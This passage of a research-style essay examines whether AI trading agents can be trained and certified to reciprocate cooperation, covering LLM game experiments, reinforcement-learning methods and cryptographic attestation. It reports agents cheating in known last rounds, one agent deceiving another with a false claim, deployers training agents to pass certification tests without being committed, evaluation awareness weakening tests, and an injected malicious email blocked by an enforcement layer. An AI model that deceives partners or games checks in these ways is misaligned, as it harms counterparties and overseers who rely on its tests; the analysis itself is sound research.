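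This result bears on the worry that companies might commit their agents to self-serving plans, such as the one that is honest only in odd weeks. A payoff maximiser convinced of the commitment would accept the plan. These models mostly refused, which would make an extortionate commitment less profitable. But the partners in this experiment never announced their plans, so the models may not have realised that refusing would never change the partner's behaviour.

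Smaller models respond less consistently. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models in 30-round games with generous and extortionate partners. The three models trained to reason before answering cooperated on average 29 points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The two trained mainly to follow instructions made almost no distinction, and one of them, Llama 3.1, cooperated more with partners that had just cheated it. A supplier dealing with such a model gains nothing from a reputation for reciprocity, because it can cheat the model without consequence.

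Some of the reasoning models defected because they considered only the current round. In round 3 of a 30-round game, Qwen3-8B calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points and defecting 4p + 1, where p is the chance that its partner would cooperate, and chose to defect. The arithmetic is right for a single round but ignores the 27 rounds that follow. A reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score increased this model's distinction between generous and extortionate partners from 53 to 80 points. The model had therefore defected because it overlooked later rounds, though a partner could easily misread this as a settled disposition to cheat.

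Jung and colleagues also ran a small version of the committed-minority experiment. Five copies of a model played ten-round games in pairs without knowing which copy they were facing. In some groups, the researchers instructed two of the five to remain cooperative and resist retaliating. When these two were present, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models and less if they were instruction-following models.

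The first result resembles what Mao and colleagues found in people, but it doesn't fit the theory well. Players told not to retaliate are close to unconditional cooperators, and a payoff maximiser has no reason to cooperate with those. The copies also saw how often players had cooperated in earlier games, so they may have been following what others did without working out that cooperation would raise their own payoffs. A better test would be to instruct the committed minority to play grim trigger.

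Huynh and colleagues found little sign of such calculation in their own game. They had each model play with five scripted partners in 1,000 games, and the model made the best response in only 186. In all 186, the best response happened to be the equal share that most models paid by default.

### How people respond to cooperative machines

Many AI agents will deal with people, whose responses also depend on what they believe about machines. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) reported that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, yet cooperated less with them and exploited them more. A payoff maximiser would also exploit an unconditional cooperator.

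People's beliefs about their partner can affect cooperation even when the partner is the same. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each played three games of 50 rounds. They thought they were playing a person, a program with fixed rules and a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo made the moves in all three. The label affected most measures of cooperation. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants, but the result suggests that an agent's reputation begins with what people assume about its kind.

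Newer evidence points towards more trust. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated dilemmas with no known last round, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated 49 per cent of the time without communication and 84 per cent when they could chat with the model before the first round. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point.

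Some participants chatted before every round with another person instead of GPT-5.2. They tended to cooperate as long as the other person did, whereas those who played the model tended to cooperate unconditionally. People playing the model usually cooperated when they had promised to, but when they had threatened to punish defection, they followed through only about half the time.

This is good for the AI's deployer but risky for the people, because it weakens the incentive to treat them honestly. Suppose a supplier's agent deals with a customer that responds to cheating with permanent defection half the time and otherwise does not punish it. With the payoffs used here, honesty is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least one half. If punishment were certain, a chance of one third would be enough.

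The participants had little reason to be more careful, since GPT-5.2 started by cooperating and rarely defected first. But these games had no announced end. When de Melo and colleagues had the same model play exactly 20 rounds with generous partners, it defected in the last round every time.

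## Whether a cooperative disposition can be trained and kept

A company that wants a committed agent would probably have to build one, since even current models that cooperate in a known last round may stop when a prompt tells them to earn as much as possible. In the supply contract, such an agent would deal honestly with a customer that does the same and stop sending good produce to one that cheats. It would also deliver honestly in week ten if the customer had paid in full in week nine, although it could gain nothing by doing so. The week-ten delivery is the hard part, because a company can get the other behavior by building a competent profit-seeker, which would only be imitating a committed agent.

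### Code and prompts

A fixed program is the simplest way to meet all these requirements. Tit-for-tat takes a few lines of code, applies the same rule in week ten as in any other week, and does not change however persuasive the customer is. But its next move depends on whether the customer has cooperated, which is rarely clear in real trade.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in words. They then had ChatGPT-4o turn each description into code, which a deployer can read and test before using. The programs written to be cooperative mostly opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat. When two of them played each other, they earned almost exactly the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation paid. When the researchers flipped 10 per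 cent of all moves at random, the average fell to 2.62 for ChatGPT-4o's programs and 2.07 for Claude's, because the programs retaliated against accidental defections.

Prompt instructions leave the model free to use its judgment about accidents, but they are a weak form of commitment. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played repeated dilemmas with an explicit moral context in the prompt. They often failed to act on it, especially when the moral choice lowered their payoff, as honest delivery in week ten does by definition. A prompt is also the easiest thing for a deployer to change.

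### Training a model to reciprocate

In reinforcement learning, a model plays many games, and training makes the moves that scored well more likely. If the score is the model's own payoff, the model usually learns to defect in these games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from several families this way in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model was partly cooperative at first and drifted towards constant defection. A company that trains its agent on profit alone may therefore unintentionally remove any cooperative disposition the agent had.

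Piche and colleagues' remedy is a method called Advantage Alignment. A move's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the average. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the player's own advantage. Leaving out the discounting of later rounds, Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

own advantage now + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now),

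where β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, the product is positive for moves that help the partner, so training favours them. If it has been doing badly, the sign flips and training favours moves that hurt the partner. The training needs both players' scores, but the finished agent does not.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained by this method cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a permanent defector, they lost only the first round. In Trust-and-Split, a harder game, two players divide ten coins each round. One values a coin at 10 points and the other at 1, but each sees only half of the information that determines which is which. They exchange messages and then state their claims at the same time. Each player averages 50 points a round if the coins always go to the one that values them more,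 but 27.5 if both always claim everything, because the coins are then split equally.

| What the training rewarded | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the sum of payoffs produced agents that cooperated almost unconditionally. They did very well with each other, but other agents could easily exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up part of the joint gain but were better protected from exploitation. They also took somewhat more than their share from the trusting agents, 44.9 points to 37.1, so they were not pure reciprocators. Untrained models prompted to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not achieve the same robust cooperation in the negotiation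 games.

Piche and colleagues then ran the test most relevant to the theory of committed types. They froze one agent and trained a new one, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent learned to cheat against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to think briefly. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. The frozen agent's fixed disposition to reciprocate thus made cooperation the best policy for a learner trained only to maximize its own score.

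It is less clear what these agents would do in an announced last round. The added term depends on past moves, so it still applies when the game is about to end. But it fades once both players always cooperate, because then no past move was better than average, while the gain from defecting in the last round remains. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, which is weak evidence that the agents had not learned to exploit a known end.

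The method is also not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs ended in malformed answers. A careful developer could discard the failed runs, but the successful ones also have a weakness as commitments. Their training is stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model, and the deployer can remove it almost as easily as it can edit a prompt.

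*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) instead trains agents against a varied pool of partners, so that they learn to work out during a game whom they are facing and adapt. Adapting leaves an agent open to extortion, but when two such agents try to extort each other, the pressure pushes both towards cooperation. The result is robust in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, an agent that looks for the best response to each partner seems closer to an imitator than to a committed type, and it has no obvious reason to stay honest in a round it knows is the last.

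### Rewarding moral behaviour directly

Developers can also write the desired conduct into the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two ethical theories. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward was based on a rule and penalized the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

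Neither reward quite describes a conditional cooperator. With the supply contract's payoffs, cooperating with a cheat yields a joint payoff of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, while defecting yields 0, so the utilitarian reward favours continuing to cooperate with the cheat. The fine deters the agent from cheating an honest partner but gives it no reason to retaliate against a dishonest one. Combining the fine with the agent's own payoff would come closer. Any fine above half a point would make the agent honest with a customer that had just paid, in every week including week ten, and its own payoff would still favour retaliation in the short run.

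Tennant and colleagues' model was given only the previous move, so it couldn't count rounds and plan to defect in the last one. This limits what its behaviour can show about commitment. The experiment did show that moral rewards could make a model unlearn selfish play learned in earlier training. That is encouraging for a developer starting from a selfish model, but it also suggests that later training could undo cooperation in the same way.

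Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked examples instead of having it learn by trial and error. They calculated the best moves for two kinds of player in a prisoner's dilemma where one side moves first, and used these as the examples. One kind of player cared only about its own payoff. The other was *homo moralis*, an economist's model of someone who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A small set of examples was enough to shift the model's strategic behaviour towards either kind of player.

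### From games to other tasks

A supplier's agent won't work by choosing between two letters on a payoff table, so what a model learns from such games has to carry over to real tasks. Some of what Tennant and colleagues' model learned carried over to other simple games of the same kind. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned anything general.

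*Pedagogical Games* tested transfer to settings less similar to the training. A model trained only on numerical games with no moral language took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on reciprocity between pairs did not transfer, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build a trading agent, because the supply contract requires reciprocity between two parties.

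Practice on games can even lower a model's payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, took models through a series of progressively more complex games, and their payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4 per cent. Developers seem able to train conditional cooperation in the game they train on, but it is still an open question whether it would carry over to other settings, such as shipping good tomatoes in the tenth week of a supply deal.

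### The deployer's half point

Suppose a company has built the agent anyway. The next table compares what its supplier's agent earns over ten weeks with what an otherwise identical agent that always defects in week ten earns.

| Customer's agent | Committed supplier | Supplier that defects only in week ten |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 10 | 10.5 |
| Defects only in week ten | 8.5 | 9 |

The committed agent earns half a point less in both rows, so the deployer can tell that it would do better with the other agent even if it knows nothing about its customers. Human cooperators in the twenty-day experiment had a similar loss.

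Half a point is only about 5 per cent of the contract, and a company might gladly accept that loss to avoid trouble, but competition makes it matter more. Suppose that 90 per cent of suppliers and customers start out committed and the rest defect only in week ten. Suppose also that after each contract, companies adopt each kind of agent in proportion to how common it was and how much it earned. The committed share then falls below one third after about 56 contracts. That takes almost eleven years for companies that sign one ten-week contract after another, but only about two months for agents that complete such a sequence of dealings in a day.

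The earlier week-nine calculation gave the same threshold of one third. When the committed share is below one third, an agent earns more by defecting from week nine than by waiting until week ten. Unravelling can then begin even among agents that never reason about each other, because their deployers do the selecting.

### Which strategies spread

Willis and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with their programs. Besides the cooperative programs, each model wrote 25 aggressive and 25 neutral ones for every style of prompt. Twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes, played one another for 1,000 rounds. Then a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its earnings, replaced a random player. This process repeated until only one attitude was left. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each setting. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude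 took over.

| Programs | A third aggressive at the start | A third, with random errors | Two thirds aggressive at the start | Two thirds, with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, standard prompt | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, after criticising its own draft | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, everyday scenario | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard prompt | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |

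An attitude with no advantage or disadvantage would take over about 33 or 67 per cent of the time, matching its initial share of the population. Aggression was therefore usually a handicap. The average payoffs explain the one clear exception when there were no errors, ChatGPT-4o's programs under the standard prompt. In a balanced population, a cooperative program averaged about 2.5 points a round and an aggressive one 2.1. With eight aggressive players out of twelve, both averaged 1.94, so selection favoured neither. Aggressive programs did badly against everyone. Against aggressive opponents, though, cooperative programs did slightly worse than aggressive ones, so they needed enough other cooperative programs in the population to make up the difference.

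Random errors mostly helped the aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because a partner cannot tell a deliberate defection from an error. Asking ChatGPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its strategies also improved the aggressive ones, but left the cooperative ones about as good as before.

These results are encouraging about open aggression, but none of the three attitudes represented the committed agent's most dangerous competitor, a player that cooperates until the last round and then cheats. In a match of 1,000 rounds, such a player would gain 2 points on a total of about 3,000, too little to affect selection among twelve players. In a ten-week contract, cheating at the end gains 5 per cent, so short contracts put the most pressure on committed agents.

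Larger groups are worse for cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three newer models write strategies for public goods games and similar dilemmas, with instructions to serve either themselves or the group. They then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of higher earners. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not retaliate against a particular cheat. This problem does not arise when two parties, such as a supplier and a customer, deal with each other directly.

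### What could make up the difference

Repeat business is the most natural remedy. Suppose that honest delivery in week ten gives the supplier some chance of another contract, while cheating ends the relationship. If the next contract would also run honestly and be worth at least 8.5 points, a 6 per cent chance of getting it outweighs the half point gained by cheating. But this incentive would also make an ordinary payoff maximiser deliver honestly, so it works whether or not the supplier is committed. It stops working when the supplier knows that there will be no renewal, which is when commitment is needed.

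Liability has a similar effect. If the customer can prove one case of cheating in five, a penalty above 2.5 points, a quarter of the contract's value, removes the temptation. Such sums are too small for a court, so a trading platform would have to collect them. Simulations give some support to penalties. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), simple rule-based agents shared a resource and copied higher earners, and cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) found that punishment also reinforced cooperation among language-model agents sharing restaurant bills. However, the punishers in that study started with instructions to always cooperate and to punish at their own expense, so their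 commitment came from the instructions.

Partner choice is different because it can reward commitment itself. Committed suppliers earn more than other suppliers if they are more likely to find committed customers and the difference in probability exceeds one third. A smaller advantage is enough when a supplier's honesty attracts more customers. With 6 per cent more contracts, an honest supplier earns more than one that cheats in the last week, whichever kind of customer it serves.

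All of this depends on what customers can see about an agent. An agent commonly known to be a payoff maximiser earns its deployer nothing, whereas one commonly known to be committed to tit-for-tat earns 8.5, because even a selfish customer cooperates with it for nine weeks. So a deployer has good reason to want a committed agent that others recognise as committed, but it would earn more, 9.5, from an agent that successfully imitated one.

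### When later training changes the agent

A deployer that resists this temptation can still lose its committed agent by accident. Companies keep training their models to write better code or handle more kinds of work, and a change in one skill may affect how the model treats its partners. Differences between successive model versions suggest that this happens, but the versions differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Testing one model repeatedly during a single training run is a better way to look for the effect.

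Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, did this with a 120-billion-parameter model. Up to nine copies of it worked together like the staff of a company on software, research and other tasks, and all received the same reward for the joint result. At intervals, the researchers had the model play games that were not part of the training, including a public goods game.

| Training step | Average contribution, as a share of each player's money |
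|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 200 | 51% |

The fall from 81 to 31 per cent took only fifty steps of training on other work. The share of runs in which nobody contributed in the final round also rose, from 23 per cent at step 100 to 71 per cent from step 150 onwards, although every version still contributed generously at the start. In effect, the training made the model behave more like an imitator.

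In a stag hunt, where everyone does best if enough players take a risk together, the share that took the risk fell from 98 to 56 per cent during the training. The model's written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff but no more often to self-interest, so a developer monitoring it for signs of greed would have found no cause for concern.

This result comes from one training run of one model, and Zarov and colleagues had no comparison run with ordinary rewards, so the cause is uncertain. Still, it is surprising that training for teamwork did not protect cooperation. Cooperation was far steadier when the rules enforced it. In a version of the public goods game where players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout training.

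A deployer could avoid such changes by freezing its agent, but it would then fall behind competitors that keep improving theirs. Otherwise it would have to repeat its tests after every update and look at the final round separately. Someone who compared only the average contributions at steps 50 and 200 would have seen 49 and 51 per cent and concluded that the training had changed nothing.

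## Whether a commitment can be certified

Customers usually cannot test an agent after every update, as its deployer can. They see the agent's offers and perhaps a record of earlier deliveries, and an imitator's record would look the same until the end. A deployer whose agent is committed would therefore like to prove it to outsiders.

A certificate might state which program or model ran, which actions an agent can take, or how it is disposed to act. Customers care most about an agent's disposition, but technical proof works best for showing which program or model ran.

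| Claim | What can prove it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| This program or model ran | Secure hardware, a repeat run or a cryptographic proof | How it will behave on new inputs |
| The agent can take only these actions | A gate that blocks all other actions | Which permitted action it will choose, and whether the rules suit their purpose |
| The agent is disposed to reciprocate | Reading the code, if the program is short enough | For a language model, its behaviour in situations nobody has tested |

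### Which program ran

The usual form of attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Suppose the supplier's company runs its agent there. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a key that only genuine chips hold. Before trading, the customer's agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

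Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that the customer then knows the expected code is running on genuine hardware with known firmware and security updates. They cite a 2025 industry survey in which 18 per cent of organisations already used such hardware protection and another 57 per cent were testing it. Some graphics processors, which large models need, now support it too, but Forough and colleagues still list the slowdown at that scale as an open problem.

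The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the proof covers only the protected area, which usually excludes outside databases and tools. A supplier's agent could run the attested code and still receive false inventory data from a company database. The fingerprint is also useful only if the customer knows what the program does.

A customer that can run the declared model itself doesn't need special hardware to check that an agent is using it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a scheme in which agents keep signed records of their inputs and outputs. A verifier feeds the recorded inputs to the declared model and flags the agent if the new outputs differ too much from the recorded ones.

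A substitute model that would give a detectably different answer in a share ε of interactions passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier accepts a risk of error α, an agent that has passed all n checks could still differ detectably from the declared model in a share of up to 1 − α^(1/n) of interactions. With α at 5 per cent, that limit is 26 per cent after ten checks, 3 per cent after a hundred and 0.3 per cent after a thousand.

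Random checks are a weak guarantee against an imitator, which needs to differ from a committed agent only at the end. In a hundred-week contract, a substitute that behaves differently only in the last week would pass a hundred random checks 37 per cent of the time. The customer can check the last week specifically, but a repeat run detects a switch only after it has happened, when no weeks remain in which to retaliate.

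Repeat runs also take about as much computing as the original runs they check, and the verifier needs access to both the model and the records. Language models do not always give the same output for the same input, so the verifier has to tolerate some difference. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the reproducibility of their outputs varied 5.8-fold. The less reproducible the declared model's outputs are, the easier it is for a similar model to pass the check in its place.

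Cryptographic proofs avoid both the special hardware and the repeat run. The supplier's computer produces a short proof that a stated program turned certain inputs into a certain output, and the customer can check it without seeing any private data. Verification takes 13.8 milliseconds in the version of Zhou's scheme that includes such proofs, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds in the version with ordinary signatures and fingerprints. Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it, because the supplier would have to account for every step of a large model's run. Related techniques that compute on encrypted data make the work 100 to 10,000 times slower, which Forough and colleagues consider impractical for models with billions of parameters. For a program as short as tit-for-tat, the extra computation would hardly matter.

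### Which actions an agent can take

Knowing the model is not enough if the agent can acquire new tools. Zhou's certificates therefore include a fingerprint of every tool the agent may use. If the agent acquires another tool, the fingerprint no longer matches and the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the change. A customer could use such a certificate to confirm that the supplier's agent has no tool for cancelling orders. But a tool that ships good tomatoes can usually ship bad ones too, so a useful certificate must also cover how the agent uses its tools.

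Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a proof to each action that it satisfies an agreed rule. The method turns the rule into a sum that equals zero only if the action obeys it. Suppose the contract requires the supplier to ship as many boxes as the customer ordered and to charge the agreed price. The corresponding expression is

(boxes shipped − boxes ordered)² + (amount charged − agreed price)².

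Neither square can be negative, so the total is zero only if both conditions hold. If the supplier ships 98 boxes instead of 100, the total is at least 4. When a rule allows either of two outcomes, such as delivery or a refund, the method multiplies their expressions, because a product is zero if either factor is. The supplier's agent then attaches a cryptographic proof that the total is zero. The proof need not reveal the numbers.

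Such a proof shows only that the numbers in the calculation fit the rule. It does not show that 100 boxes really left the warehouse or, as Gabbay stresses, that the rule was the right one.

### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes a more complete system, in which an agent cannot act until it has proved that the action respects the contract. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

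1. The two sides write the contract in a formal language. It lists the conditions that must always hold, the goal, the deadline and the tools the agent may use. For questions of judgement, such as how good a hotel is, they appoint an "expert", for example a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its verdict.
2. Both sides use attestation to check the *Airlock*, the program that will enforce the contract. A third party can host it.
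3. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent runs inside it and can reach the outside world only through the listed tools.
4. To use a tool, the agent submits its request together with a proof. The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier statement.
5. The Airlock checks the proof. If it is valid, the action goes ahead. If not, nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
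6. Once the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the visa is refused or the deadline passes, it refunds the fee.

Each tool comes with a model D of the situations that could arise while it runs. The agent must prove that, in every current situation that fits what it can see, D covers the request and every situation D allows satisfies the contract. For example, if the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,100 keeps to the budget. No valid proof exists for a booking capped at €1,200, because the total could reach €2,100.

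The argument does not depend on the agent's motives. In the example, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address it found in a malicious email. The Airlock blocks both attempts without detecting either the conflict of interest or the attack.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published the definitions and proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked the mathematics. They have not tested the system with agents doing real work, and the travel example is an illustration. They leave open how often agents would find the proofs in time, what the arrangement would cost, and whether people would write contracts that capture what they want. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. The guarantee also fails if a tool's model leaves out something that can happen.

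An agent inside an Airlock can count as a committed type even if it cares only about profit, because it has no other strategy. The Airlock's rules can depend on past events, so they could allow the supplier's agent to ship poor produce only if the customer had just cheated. The rules would not change over time. The Airlock cannot make an idle agent deliver, but it can hold the payment until delivery, which would also stop the customer from withholding it.

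However, an Airlock cannot check whether tomatoes are fresh. If the two sides appointed an expert to judge photographs, the supplier could photograph only its best tomatoes. A certificate of permitted actions doesn't help with the parts of a deal that nobody can write down or observe, which is where commitment is most valuable.

### Why a known model can have an unknown disposition

If the attested program is tit-for-tat, the customer can read its few lines and work out what it will do in every situation, so proving which program is running also proves how it will behave. A language model's fingerprint identifies billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether the model will deliver honestly in week ten. The same model can also behave very differently under another prompt, so the certificate would have to cover the supplier's instructions, which the supplier may want to keep secret.

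Even a developer with complete access to its own models can make only probabilistic claims about their alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models as "very unlikely". One limitation it lists is that misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find than the company expects. A supplier's agent that becomes dishonest only in the last week of a contract would be a mild commercial example of this problem.

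Testing can narrow the uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 90 cooperative last rounds in the games run by de Melo and colleagues are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, by the formula for repeat runs and at the same 5 per cent risk of error. That rate would be low enough for most produce contracts, but it applies only to games, prompts and partners like those in the test. Behavioural tests are also less informative when a model suspects it is being tested. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96 per cent of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

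A supplier could have a short attested program decide whether to reciprocate and a language model handle the conversation. But the language model would often have to judge whether the customer had cooperated, so a supplier that wanted to cheat could do so by having the model find fault with a customer that had paid in full.

### What certification does to imitators

If these difficulties were solved and every committed supplier had a reliable certificate, customers could conclude that a supplier without one is a payoff maximiser. Such a supplier would have no reason to imitate a committed type, so both sides would defect from week one.

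The effect on the market depends on whether deployers can change their agents. Take ten-week contracts in which 40 per cent of suppliers are committed to tit-for-tat and all customers are payoff maximisers.

| Situation | Average for suppliers | Average for customers |
|---|---|---|
| No certificates, 40% committed | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Full certification, 40% committed | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Full certification, all suppliers switch to committed agents | 8.5 | 10.5 |

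Without certificates, the other 60 per cent of suppliers deliver honestly for eight weeks and cheat in the ninth. Certification ends this cooperation, and at first both sides lose more than half their earnings. But an uncertified supplier now earns nothing and could earn 8.5 with a certified agent, so its deployer should switch if the certificate costs less than that. Once all have switched, customers earn more than before certification, while suppliers earn slightly less because they can no longer profit from cheating in week nine.

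Certification also removes the usual reason to drop a commitment, the half point gained by defecting in week ten. If customers can see the planned defection, a payoff-maximising customer has no week-ten cooperation to lose by cheating in week nine, so it cheats first. The supplier then earns 7.5 points, one less than with an agent committed to the end. But if the customers are themselves committed to tit-for-tat, the supplier still gains by defecting in week ten.

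A customer that checks certificates doesn't need to rely on its past experience with suppliers, so its trust in certified suppliers doesn't fade when uncertified ones turn out to be imitators.

Some imitation could continue even under full certification if customers check certificates in private. A supplier without a certificate may not know whether a particular customer has checked. As in the earlier example with three states of the world, that doubt can keep both sides cooperating for a while. A public register that everyone is known to consult would remove the doubt and end the imitation.

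Real certificates are likely to be incomplete or unreliable. The next table starts from the same 40 per cent and applies Bayes' rule.

| Certification | Chance that a certified supplier is committed | Chance that an uncertified supplier is committed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| Full and accurate | 100% | 0% |
| Partial: half of committed suppliers have certificates | 100% | 25% |
| Noisy: 90% of committed suppliers pass the test, and so do 10% of the others | 86% | 7% |

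Under partial certification, an honest supplier may lack a certificate because it is small or uses unsupported hardware, so imitators can still pass as honest suppliers that lack certificates. In the ten-week contract, imitators can still follow the original pattern of eight honest weeks if the chance that an uncertified supplier is committed stays above one third, which it does while fewer than a quarter of committed suppliers have certificates. In a long contract, a much smaller chance is enough to sustain cooperation. If 90 per cent of committed suppliers had certificates, the chance that an uncertified supplier is committed would be about 6 per cent. By the 1982 bound, both sides would still cooperate in at least 738 rounds of a 1,000-round contract with an uncertified supplier.

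Noisy certification can help most where committed suppliers are rare. If only 10 per cent are committed, a supplier that passes the test in the last row has a 50 per cent chance of being committed. That is high enough to sustain eight honest weeks in the contract, whereas 10 per cent is too low. But payoff maximisers that pass then earn 9.5, more than the 8.5 that committed suppliers earn, so deployers have a strong incentive to train agents to pass the test rather than to be committed. Once more than 20 per cent of payoff maximisers pass, a certificate no longer raises the chance that a supplier is committed above one third.

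Customers would need this error rate to interpret a certificate, but developers do not yet report enough to estimate it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

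### When people see that a partner is not committed

Economists at Ohio State University tested the prediction that cooperation collapses once players know their partner is a payoff maximiser. They had 264 participants play ten-round dilemmas in which one player moved first in each round. Everyone played five games with different partners and then, unexpectedly, five more. In the second set, some first movers saw their partner's full record from the earlier games and others did not. During the first five games, participants did not know that anyone would see their records, so imitators had no reason to hide their defections near the end of a game.

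Cooperation rose when the records were visible. First movers cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds when they could see the partner's record and 53 per cent when they could not. Second movers were willing to return cooperation 73 per cent of the time when records were visible and 68 per cent when they were not. The two groups had been almost identical in the first five games. These average differences are modest and could be due to chance, but cooperation clearly did not collapse. Of the 12 second movers whose records exposed them as imitators, nine became more cooperative and none became a consistent defector.

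First movers used the records. In 68 per cent of games, those who usually began by cooperating defected before an exposed imitator did, compared with 42 per cent when they had no record to consult. But they tried to defect just before their partner instead of reasoning back to round 1. Players who were more distrustful learned from the records that others cooperated for longer than they had feared, and became more willing to cooperate themselves.

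For trading agents, this suggests that uncertified suppliers might keep some of their business, at least with human customers. Language models may react similarly, since most of those Pal and colleagues tested ignored a known last round. The experiment is less informative about players who expect exposure, because they can behave well for the sake of their record. *Play it Again* (Kamei and Putterman, 2016) reports an experiment in which people chose their own partners. Their investment in a cooperative reputation grew after restarts when information was good and cooperation paid well, although defection near the end also began earlier.

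A past record also does not certify a commitment, because it shows what a player did when nobody was checking, and a certificate would have to show what the player will do in the last round.

### Certified threats and demands

The strongest objection to certification is that it works equally well for bad commitments. Suppose a supplier certifies that its agent follows the odd-week plan described earlier. A payoff-maximising customer does best to tolerate the plan for eight weeks and then defect.

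| Certified plan of the supplier | Supplier's total over ten weeks | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Honest only in odd weeks | 9.5 | 3.5 |

The supplier gains one point and the customer loses seven. The self-serving program is about as short as tit-for-tat, so it is just as easy to certify.

Even a small chance that a player is obstinate can delay agreement and waste part of the gain. In a bargaining model that Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, two players divide a gain, and each might be an obstinate type that insists on a fixed share. Suppose the gain is 10 points, both players are equally patient, and each sees a 1 per cent chance that the other will never accept less than 6. Ordinary players imitate the obstinate type and wait for the other to give in. In equilibrium, each expects no more from waiting than the 4 points it would get by giving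 in at once, so delay wastes about 2 of the 10 points. This loss does not shrink as the obstinate type becomes rarer, provided that it is equally rare on both sides.

A small advantage in reputation changes the outcome sharply. If one player's chance of being obstinate is 10 per cent and the other's is still 1 per cent, the second gives in immediately nine times out of ten, and the first expects 5.8 points even if it is not obstinate. A deployer would therefore gain from even a noisy certificate that its agent is obstinate. With a perfect certificate, it could demand 9 points and a payoff maximiser would accept the remaining one. If both deployers had certified such demands, they would never reach a deal.

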